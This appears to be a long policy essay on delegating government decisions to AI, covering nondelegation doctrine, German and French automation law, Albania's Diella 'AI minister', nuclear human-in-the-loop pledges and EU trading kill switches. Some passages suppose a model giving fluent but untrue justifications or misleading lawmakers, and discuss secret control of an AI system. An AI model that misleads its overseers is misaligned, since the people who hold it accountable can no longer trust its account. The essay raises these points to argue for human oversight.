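The best-known argument that AI can satisfy these rules predates today's language models. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) considered machine-learning systems that would decide individual cases or choose among possible regulations. Such a system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, such as the number of accidents a rule would prevent. They reasoned that if Congress may tell an agency to act in the "public interest", then a goal precise enough for a computer to optimise must be intelligible too.

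They also had to explain why handing power to software isn't at least as bad as handing it to coal producers. They argued that an algorithm has no self-interest and optimises whatever officials specify, and that officials keep control because they can reject a result, change the specification or "pull the plug". They also compared the algorithm to a measuring instrument. An official who uses a thermometer to decide how to store fish hasn't delegated anything to the thermometer. In a 2004 case about limits on radio station ownership, a federal appeals court let the FCC rely on a private company's audience measurements because the Commission still judged whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

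This argument is persuasive for the systems Coglianese and Lehr had in mind. They said explicitly that algorithms do not set their own objective functions and cannot write regulations from scratch, so people would have to supply both the goal and the possible rules. If officials write a list of inspection schedules and a program picks the one likely to prevent the most accidents, the program is fairly close to a measuring instrument such as a thermometer.

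A thermometer measures the temperature of the fish, but a person has to decide what temperature is safe. A language model that reads claims for hardship payments is much less like a thermometer. An official can type in the statute's own words, "help people in serious hardship", and the model will produce a decision for each file without anybody having turned the phrase into a number. The developer chose the model's objective function to train a general-purpose system, not to define hardship, so the model supplies that definition case by case.

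Their point about self-interest has weakened too. Even without a motive like a coal producer's interest in profit, a model can favour one answer for reasons that no official chose. In the coin-flip trial described earlier, the researchers assigned the agent's preferences, and most analysts adopted them. A vendor could do the same, or training could produce preferences by accident. Coglianese and Lehr conceded that people may be unable in practice to control a fast system while it is running, though they thought the power to disable or modify it afterwards would usually be enough.

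Still, their conclusion may hold up better than their reasons for it. The intelligible-principle test concerns what Congress told the agency. If "serious hardship" is clear enough for an agency, a court could decide that the doctrine requires nothing more, whether a person or a machine at the agency applies the phrase. The 2025 ruling also supports their conclusion because it makes formal approval sufficient.

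Other parts of American law now look more likely to restrain an agency. Many statutes give a power to "the Secretary" or "the Administrator", and Coglianese and Lehr expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable view that such a statute lets it rely on machine learning. They warned that this deference might not last, and the Supreme Court ended it in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great significance. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that the two together have met the majority's concerns about excessive delegation in another way. An agency that handed an entire national benefits programme to AI under a statute from the 1970s might have trouble showing that Congress had authorised it.

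People who lose their benefits can also invoke the constitutional right to due process. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's costs. This test can favour a machine, since with the error rates assumed earlier for the benefits agency, the system would make fewer mistakes than unaided caseworkers. Coglianese and Lehr note that the Court in *Mathews* accepted a procedure in which 3.3% of decisions were reversed on appeal, while other courts have objected to error rates of around 50%. But reversals on appeal understate mistakes, because many people with good cases never appeal.

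An older case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), comes closer to reserving a decision for a human. The Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their payments. Coglianese and Lehr accept that *Goldberg* might still rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits. But the right applies to people who already receive welfare, so it may not help the agency's new applicants.

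Scholars disagree about whether the rest of administrative law is an obstacle. Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks AI is hard to reconcile with the principles that agencies judge people individually by announced criteria, that regulations fit their purpose, and that outsiders can review decisions. But Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of algorithms might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the present system does. Bell's objection is stronger where a model applies an unstated idea of hardship, because applicants can't prepare for criteria that nobody has announced. But where the criterion is last month's income, an algorithm's decision could well be easier to check than an official's.

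### Administrative law as a model

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo looks to administrative law for ways to control AI. Legislatures already depend on agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo argues that AI systems pose a similar problem, so people who want to use AI to help govern AI can borrow some of the solutions. They should delegate for limited purposes, require reasons, let the public take part, and accept that relying on others' expertise is sometimes sensible.

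He also thinks it might be best to mark some areas as non-delegable because of their significance for human life. His examples are military use of autonomous AI and critical risk thresholds, the levels of danger that trigger action against an AI system.

The reservation is fairly weak. Caputo would let AI systems design even these mechanisms if humans gave "significant" instruction and oversight. Later, he suggests that a company could reasonably let an AI set the thresholds for running full safety evaluations, provided that the company gave it clear guidance and perhaps had an accountable human accept or reject the result. Humans would then keep the final approval but delegate most of the thinking. Anyone who must approve a threshold that only the AI understands is in much the same position as the caseworkers.

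The nondelegation doctrine is also an odd model for a firm boundary, because courts have enforced it against only two statutes. The major questions doctrine, which Caputo mentions alongside it, is probably a better one. Under a similar rule for AI, nobody could hand it an important function without explicit permission from the legislature. That would at least force a vote, though the legislature could still approve.

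Caputo's proposal about reasons is harder to assess. American courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical decision was correct, so they check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons at the time. Caputo thinks that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning could provide a stronger guarantee than courts get from human agencies. If the tools don't work, requiring reasons may achieve less with AI than with officials, because a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any outcome in seconds.

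### Germany: no discretion, no full automation

Article 33(4) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the state, as a rule, to entrust the regular exercise of sovereign authority to members of the public service who owe it a special duty of service and loyalty. In practice this means career civil servants. Opponents of automated government have a respectable argument that the article forbids it, because software can't owe loyalty, but the argument would probably fail in routine cases. The article's wording is about which people the state should employ, and the phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions. The government could also argue that civil servants still exercise the authority when they run the software.

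Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act is more precise. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, meaning room for judgment that courts will not second-guess. An agency therefore needs specific legal authority before it automates, a requirement that the EU's AI Act leaves open. The "legal provision" can be a regulation made under a statute, so the permission need not come from parliament itself.

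The condition about discretion protects less than it seems to. If a statute provides that an agency "may" accept a late application, the agency has discretion, so an official has to decide. But German lawyers usually treat a vague term such as "serious hardship" differently. If courts can review in full whether an applicant meets the description, the agency has no margin of assessment, and section 35a arguably doesn't prevent a machine from deciding. Yet people who want functions reserved for humans tend to care about judgments such as what counts as serious hardship.

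Section 35a might not apply to a German benefits agency, because social benefits have their own provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It allows fully automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also take account of relevant facts a claimant supplies that the automatic procedure would miss. That would help a parent who tells the agency about a disabled child, as long as the agency's system identifies the fact as relevant.

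Legislators can also get around the discretion rule by writing laws that contain less discretion. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a federal bill to reduce bureaucracy, repeats the government's aim of drafting laws that make automation possible. The bill amends the Administrative Procedure Act but not section 35a. Bavaria has its own procedure act for state authorities. A bill before the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, would add a sentence that allows fully automated decisions and contains neither of the federal conditions.

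### France: rules that rewrite themselves

In 2018, French senators challenged a data protection law that let public bodies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the law but set limits on it. The body responsible for the algorithm must control how it works and changes, so that the body can explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council therefore held that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without that body's control and validation can't be the sole basis for an individual administrative decision. Someone who appeals to the administration is also entitled to a new decision that doesn't rest on the algorithm alone.

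The French rule comes closer than the German one to protecting human choice of rules. An official may let the machine apply a test, but must know what the test is and approve any changes to it. The benefits agency could not lawfully base a refusal solely on software that inferred a hardship threshold from ten years of files and then kept adjusting it unsupervised.

The ban on self-revision may now matter less than it appears, because developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before an agency uses it, so the agency could argue that the model never revises its rules. The duty to explain is more demanding. A model can easily generate an explanation of why it refused a claim, but the agency would need some reason to think the explanation was true. If courts insisted on that, the duty could exclude many systems whose settings stay fixed.

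The Conseil constitutionnel still listed the decision among its case law on algorithms in a file it prepared for a 2023 case.

### The nominal human and the private company

The United States, Germany and France have each protected something worth keeping. American law, at least in theory, reserves the choice of broad goals for Congress, and the German rule keeps some discretionary decisions with officials. The French decision requires that someone in government be able to account for the rules a machine applies.

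But section 35a covers only decisions made *entirely* by automatic means, and the French ban covers only algorithms that are the *sole* basis for a decision. Both therefore have the loophole that Green found in restrictions on "solely" automated decisions, though the French duty to explain could still cause problems for an agency that used the loophole. In the United States, nominal approval is close to what the Supreme Court requires. These rules are therefore worst at preventing de facto delegation, which is also the form of delegation that an overstretched agency can most easily fall into.

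Mei and Broyde want constitutional law to do more. Under their proposal, bodies such as tenant councils and tribal governments could authorise or reject the state's algorithmic systems within their own domains, and individuals could refuse to submit to a system that intruded on their conscience without proving that it had harmed them. Muller left open who the "we" is that decides whether to use AI, and the proposal gives an unusually definite answer. But it rests on early modern Protestant ideas about covenants and lawful resistance, and American judges who have accepted "public interest" as a sufficient instruction seem unlikely to adopt it.

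Even that proposal is mainly about the state. A bank that lets a model refuse mortgages, or a payments company that lets one close accounts, isn't exercising public power in the constitutional sense, so a court has no delegation to review. Yet either decision can harm a family as much as losing a benefit. Caputo notes that AI companies already use automated "routers" to decide how much computing power to spend on a user's request. He suggests that if access to computing power becomes essential to ordinary life, users may need enforceable rights to it, and the companies or governments that distribute it may need rules like those for public benefits. A legislature would have to create those rights, because the nondelegation doctrine doesn't apply to a company allocating its own computing power.

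## What happens when an AI is given public office?

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his new cabinet as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that the bot would award every public tender, a job that has long attracted bribery and threats. That would have formally delegated the decisions to an AI, but Albania's legal documents describe a much smaller role.

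### The title and the decree

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister on 12 September. Article 2 of the decree, as quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'". Three days later Begaj appointed sixteen ministers, and Diella wasn't one of them. Diella appears in the Albanian Government's official cabinet list only in Rama's entry, as one of his responsibilities.

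The president's office described Article 2 as giving the prime minister "a specific function", according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* When journalists asked Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, The Denver Gazette reported. Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

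Legal responsibility therefore lay with Rama from the start. The decrees gave Diella no vote in cabinet and no power to sign a contract.

Rama nevertheless presented Diella to parliament as a minister. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that on 18 September he gave it part of his own speaking time, arguing that the decree made it one of his responsibilities. An avatar in traditional Albanian dress appeared on the chamber's screens and told lawmakers, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members protested and walked out, and the government's programme passed with 82 votes, according to Fortune (2025).

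### What did Diella do?

Before its promotion, Diella was a chatbot. Albania's National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (2026). From January 2025 it did useful clerical work that involved no obvious discretion, helping people navigate the government's online portal. By September it had helped issue 36,600 digital documents and provided nearly 1,000 services, according to official figures in Brussels Signal (2025).

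The procurement job was a plan for ministries to gradually give up the power to choose the winners of tenders. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a more modest arrangement, in which Diella would help to draft the terms of reference, specify who may bid, set price limits and check that bidders' documents were complete. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage, and the system would keep an audit trail.

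That plan keeps the final decision with people, but the earlier steps can largely settle the outcome, as they did in the coin-flip trial. Suppose a ministry wants a bridge, and the system proposes that bidders must already have built three bridges longer than 200 metres. If only one company qualifies, the official who awards the contract has nothing left to decide. The human expert could strike out the requirement, but only if they noticed it was unnecessary.

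Diella may not have got even that far in its first weeks. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. "Right now, Diella is just a chatbot, not an autonomous system," Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told the broadcaster. Rama came to describe it similarly. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. He added that nobody had made it responsible for governing and that its job was to process data quickly.

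### The Court and the agency

Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported that Sali Berisha, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, accused the president of seriously violating the constitution and promised to take the decree to the Constitutional Court. Thirty-nine of the party's MPs then challenged the provisions on Diella in both decrees. They argued that the government had created a ministerial structure and assigned powers without a basis in the constitution or existing law, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

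On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the challenge. According to the Court's announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the challenge did not fit any of three kinds of case that the Court may hear. The Court can review general rules, but the provisions had a legal effect only on Rama and created no new powers or structures. It can settle disputes between branches of the state over their powers, but the lawmakers were not a party to such a dispute and had suffered no direct harm from one. It can also examine whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that this case involved no office-holder.

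The full reasoning followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court's view that the virtual minister is a computer program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. The Court also found that Diella is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility, and regards it as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

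On the majority's reasoning, the eligibility rules that exist to keep unsuitable people out of high office don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person. The less legal standing a system has, the fewer constitutional checks a government has to pass before giving it a title. This is harmless if the title is only symbolic, but it means the eligibility rules give no protection against a program that makes decisions in practice.

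But the Court also held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them. This principle could matter more than the result. If Diella one day chose the winner of a tender on its own, a losing bidder could cite it to argue that nobody with legal authority had made the decision. That argument would be much weaker if an official had signed off on the choice, even hurriedly.

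By September 2026 AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Anti-corruption prosecutors suspect its former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and several others of belonging to a structured criminal group. Gazeta Jon's *Dosja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026) lists unequal treatment of bidders and money laundering among the charges in the case. The investigation was still open in October, when Karçanaj was under a court order to report to the authorities, according to BalkanWeb's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

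Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The reported charges don't establish that. They concern people and tenders, and would be just as serious if AKSHI had never built a chatbot. But they do weaken the promise of incorruptible procurement, because the agency under suspicion built the supposedly incorruptible system.

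In late 2026 the decrees remain in force and Rama remains responsible for Diella, but his claims about it have become more modest. In September 2025 he promised tenders "100 per cent free of corruption". Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that a year later, at the United Nations General Assembly, he presented Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

### Candidates, a party leader and a cabinet adviser

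Other AI politicians have mostly received less authority than the headlines suggested. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He won 327 of about 11,500 votes, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. If he had won, Miller himself would have been the mayor and could have ignored the chatbot's advice. Andrew Gray, a lawyer who stood for the British parliament in 2023 as an "AI-powered" candidate, got 99 votes out of 36,000.

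In September 2025 a small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI would become its leader after its founder stepped down over heavy election losses. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, was to assist the AI. The party had no seats in the national parliament, so any leader would have had little public power.

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a National AI System would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. An adviser has no formal authority, but it can acquire a lot of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, if ministers rarely have time to form their own views. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, since cabinets deliberate in private.

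Romania's experience is a reason to be sceptical of such announcements. In 2023 its government introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" that was supposed to summarise what citizens wanted. Kayser-Bril reports that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion was staged, and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025. Ion had no authority, and it isn't clear that the government learned anything from it.

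### Answerable, removable and punishable

Opponents of AI office-holders argue that the public needs someone who must explain a decision, can lose office over it, and can go to prison if it was a crime. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, which no algorithm can be. Engin and colleagues make a similar argument about government decisions in general.

Formally, Albania meets the objection because Prime Minister Rama answers for Diella. Parliament can question him, voters can remove him and prosecutors can charge him. But lawmakers have less control than they would over an ordinary procurement minister, whom they could press the prime minister to dismiss without bringing down the government. If they lose confidence in Diella and Rama stands by it, they would have to remove Rama himself, and few governing parties would bring down their own government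 over a badly run tender.

Diella also cannot answer questions the way a minister must. Its speech to parliament was a video message. A newer system could hold a fluent conversation with lawmakers, but it would lose nothing by misleading them.

The weakest objection to AI officials is that they would be hard to remove. A government can switch off a program without paying a pension or losing a faction's support, provided it has kept some other way to do the work. Albania could presumably manage without its virtual minister at present, since human officials ran procurement before it was appointed.

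Punishment is more difficult because the threat of prison cannot deter a program, just as a bribe cannot tempt it. The threat has to deter the people who build, instruct and maintain the system, and investigators can only find those people if someone has recorded who did what. As of October 2025, the Albanian government had disclosed nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervision, DW reported. Semanaj complained that nobody outside knew who was responsible for maintaining it.

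Blame for the avatar is much easier to assign. Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor, says she never agreed to the use of her face and voice for Diella and has sued the government, as Shehu reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). Her complaint is about something visible, and she has an institution to sue. A company that lost a tender because of a hidden weighting in the software might never learn that it had grounds for complaint.

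### Can a machine represent citizens?

Another objection applies even to a machine that makes excellent decisions. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representing people means acting in their interest while being responsive to them. An AI system might do both. According to Kayser-Bril, the New Zealand researchers who built SAM, a conversational bot, promised that it would provide "true representation" of people's wishes.

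Those who want to reserve political office for humans can reply that representation is a relationship between citizens. A member of parliament pays the taxes she votes for and lives under the laws she makes. Her voters chose a fellow citizen, and any of them could in principle have stood against her. A machine might predict accurately what those voters want, but it does not live with the consequences as they do, so on this view it is more like an opinion poll than a representative.

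This reply is persuasive when applied to lawmakers, but not very persuasive when applied to the job Albania planned for Diella. A clerk who checks whether a bid includes the right certificates doesn't represent anybody, and voters don't elect procurement officers. The argument would apply much more strongly to a vote in cabinet, where ministers decide policy for the whole country, but Diella has no such vote.

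The title may still have done some harm to representation. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's programme or its legitimacy. He also feared the suggestion that "pure intelligence" could replace parliamentary control of the government. Rama could have these effects without transferring any power. But the opposition chose to walk out when it could have stayed to discuss the programme.

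### Who controls the clean machine?

The best argument for Diella is that human procurement officials have often been corrupt. Rama promised that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to the Tirana Times (2025). A program has no relatives who might need a contract or be threatened by a criminal gang. In a country with endemic corruption, reserving such work for humans may protect the people who take bribes.

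Kayser-Bril argues that the machine would move the corruption somewhere harder to see. Whoever controls the code or the training data could favour certain bidders, and if nobody can audit the system, they would leave no trace. Collusion between an official and a company is risky because either may confess or make a mistake, and an opaque system removes much of that risk.

Suppose 100 officials award ten tenders each, and five of them are corrupt and rig all of theirs, so 50 of the 1,000 tenders are rigged. Now suppose a single AI system awards all 1,000, and there is a 2% chance that somebody secretly controls it. Even if that person would rig every tender, the expected number of rigged tenders is 20. On average, the system produces fewer rigged tenders than the officials as long as the chance of secret control is below 5%.

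But the average doesn't show how much the worst cases differ. One person is very unlikely to control every contract in the country when there are 100 officials, but there is a 2% chance of this with one system. That person would probably be clever enough to rig only the most valuable contracts. Someone who secretly controlled procurement could also use the money to stay in power. This is a serious reason to keep many humans in the process, even though some of them will be corrupt.

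The comparison depends on whether outsiders can inspect the system. An audit trail of the kind McCarthy Tétrault describes would make secret control much riskier, especially if a body independent of the prime minister kept the records. Diella was a poor test of whether an AI can resist corruption, because the government published so little about the system it promised would make tenders transparent.

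Some citizens would accept the risk. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. About 51% of the Europeans were in favour, including 66% of Spaniards, while 69% of British respondents were against. The question was hypothetical, and some people may just have wanted fewer politicians. Support has been much lower in actual elections, where Miller won about 3% of the vote and Gray about 0.3%, though obscure candidates usually lose regardless of what they promise. DW reports that Albanians aren't sure Diella should have the power to decide, but cites no poll.

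Even clear majority support wouldn't settle whether an AI should hold public office. Voters can authorise a government that uses AI to award tenders, as they can authorise other policies. But they would still need to be able to change their minds, and to learn enough about the system to know whether it had delivered the corruption-free tendering that won their support.

The other reply to those who would reserve office for humans is that officials already sign a lot of work prepared by machines, so giving the machine a title is at least honest. This would be a good argument if governments gave titles to their most influential systems, but Albania seems to have done nearly the opposite. Rama explained that Diella makes no decisions while he was presenting Startup Albania, a platform that will use AI to process grant applications. He said it would eliminate traditional bureaucracy and never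 say "come back tomorrow". The platform has no avatar and no cabinet seat. But if the officials in charge of it approve its results as quickly as the caseworkers at the benefits agency approve theirs, it will have more real authority over who gets public money than the virtual minister had in its first weeks.

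## Which critical decisions have states already agreed to keep for humans?

Albania gave an AI system a title but left the legal power with people. Other governments have promised to keep particular decisions for humans. The best-known promises concern nuclear weapons, but narrower rules cover courts and financial markets, and Montana's legislature considered one for infrastructure.

### The nuclear promises

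In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In it, they undertook to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They called this long-standing policy, so by their own account they didn't have to change anything.

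When US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that people must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asia Financial reported that China's official summary of the meeting also included this agreement. The statement is narrower than the Western formula, which also covers the information that reaches a leader before the decision and the steps that carry out the order. Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

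The US Congress put a version into law in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the section's statement of US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Under that principle, a person must act before a launch order takes effect. Unlike the other two texts, this is a statute, but a statement of policy that uses "should" gives a court very little to enforce. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

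The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, lists similar statements by Russia, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states not on its list. The association describes a "broad but loose consensus". The states haven't agreed on definitions or on limits to the use of AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers aren't holding talks on how to implement or enforce the principle.

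### What the promises leave to machines

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, lists situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands among the functions of a nuclear command, control and communications system. Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a machine could detect missiles, estimate where they were heading and draft the president's options without violating it.

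The 2022 wording is stricter because it requires human involvement in the actions "critical to informing" a decision. But the three governments didn't specify which actions are critical, and an officer who watches a screen while software classifies a radar signal is arguably involved. Britain openly allowed for such use of AI in its defence AI strategy, published the month before, when it promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

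The warning can matter more than the final decision. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, about 99% of its alarms are false. A president who hears only that the system catches 99% of attacks could easily conclude that 99% of its alarms are real. Advisers who understand the arithmetic would look for independent evidence, but they may struggle to find any if one AI system has already merged the radar, satellite and intelligence data into a single assessment. A human would then be deciding on a premise supplied by a machine, as with the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo.

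Even so, keeping machines out of nuclear early warning altogether would probably be a mistake. People can't interpret raw sensor data fast enough without computers, and a better classifier might produce fewer false alarms. But states may also keep deepening their use of AI because they hope for a strategic advantage, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

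Another promise in the 2022 paper may do more for human judgment. The three governments promised to keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. Like the caseworkers at the hypothetical benefits agency, a president could have the authority to decide but not the time. However, an attacker partly controls how much time leaders have.

### Nine nuclear-armed states and no votes in favour

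On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted for *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands that humans keep control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems won't "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell international forums voluntarily how they implement those policies.

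The resolution isn't binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No state with nuclear weapons voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States thus opposed a demand that closely resembled their own promise. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered after the committee vote in October, they objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, then repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word. RSIS reports that Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked both differences in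 how nuclear states manage their systems and risks outside nuclear command.

RSIS also suggests that the opponents wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This is plausible, because a government that makes its own promise can decide what "critical" means, but it has less freedom once 118 other states have asked it to explain how it keeps humans in control. The United States raised a similar objection to a separate resolution on military AI, saying it risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

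A newer understanding between Washington and Beijing is wider in scope and even vaguer. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second wording would let a general launch an operation in which drones then chose every target. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

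Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin at the same summit. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and made no arms-control commitments. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions.

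### Chinese judges and their software

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on the use of AI in the courts. It bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. They may also decline to use AI or stop using it at any time.

The opinion goes further than the recital on judging in the EU's AI Act, because it addresses the courts directly and lets judges refuse the tool. A caseworker at the benefits agency, by contrast, can reject a recommendation but can't ask for a file without one. The opinion is judicial policy, not legislation, so a litigant would struggle to overturn a judgment just because the judge had relied too heavily on software. Superior courts and court managers would have to notice that overreliance.

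They may have other priorities, since the opinion is mainly a plan for using more AI. The Court wanted software to recommend similar cases, help draft judgments and warn when a judgment departs from the usual result. A judge who ignores a recommendation might therefore trigger an alert to a supervisor. Consistency between judges is a reasonable aim, and an alert could catch a corrupt or careless ruling. But the right to disregard the software is worth less if exercising it makes a judge look like a problem.

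Heavy caseloads also give judges a strong reason to sign a competent draft. By the Court's own count, Chinese courts received more than 45 million cases in 2023, roughly 350 for each judge. The reservation keeps formal authority with judges but leaves room for de facto delegation in ordinary cases.

### Montana drops the human takeover

Montana enacted the Right to Compute Act in April 2025. It mainly limits government restrictions on owning and using computing resources, but it also has a section on critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly.

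The bill as introduced would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to conduct a yearly test of a plan for running the facility without the AI.

The enacted text requires much less. After deploying the system, the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. A company could comply with a policy that only discussed the risk, though a prudent electricity company would want a way to return to manual control and may well include one in its policy.

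The original version would have been expensive for some operators. A water utility can install a switch cheaply, but after the switch turns off the AI, somebody has to run the pumps. The utility would need to keep enough trained people available for an event that might never happen. Cost may not be why legislators dropped the requirement, but without it, Montana's law doesn't reserve any decision for a human.

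### Cancelling every order at once

The EU's rule for trading firms is the most exact of these measures. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. Each firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without halting all its trading.

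This rule requires that people be able to stop trading algorithms. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does. People don't have to approve individual trades. Algorithms place and withdraw orders in fractions of a second, so requiring human approval would end that kind of trading.

The losses of Knight Capital, an American broker, show why quick intervention matters. On 1 August 2012, faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. If the losses had accumulated evenly and someone had stopped the orders after five minutes, the firm would have lost about $51 million.

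It would still have lost the $51 million, because a kill switch cancels waiting orders but doesn't reverse completed trades. The regulation also requires the *firm* to be able to cancel orders, so a firm could let another program decide when to do it. That may be sensible when each minute costs $10 million, but then the power to stop is no longer reserved entirely for a person.

Enforcement is fairly ordinary. Each firm assesses its own systems every year in a report that its risk managers write, its internal auditors examine and its senior management approves. National regulators supervise the firms and can ask for the records. Self-assessment is open to abuse, but a regulator can at least ask a firm to demonstrate that its switch works, whereas nobody can ask a nuclear power for a similar demonstration.

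| Function | Who decides | Binding? | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing and executing nuclear decisions (US, UK and France, 2022) | Humans control or take part in "critical" actions | No, a political promise | No outside check |
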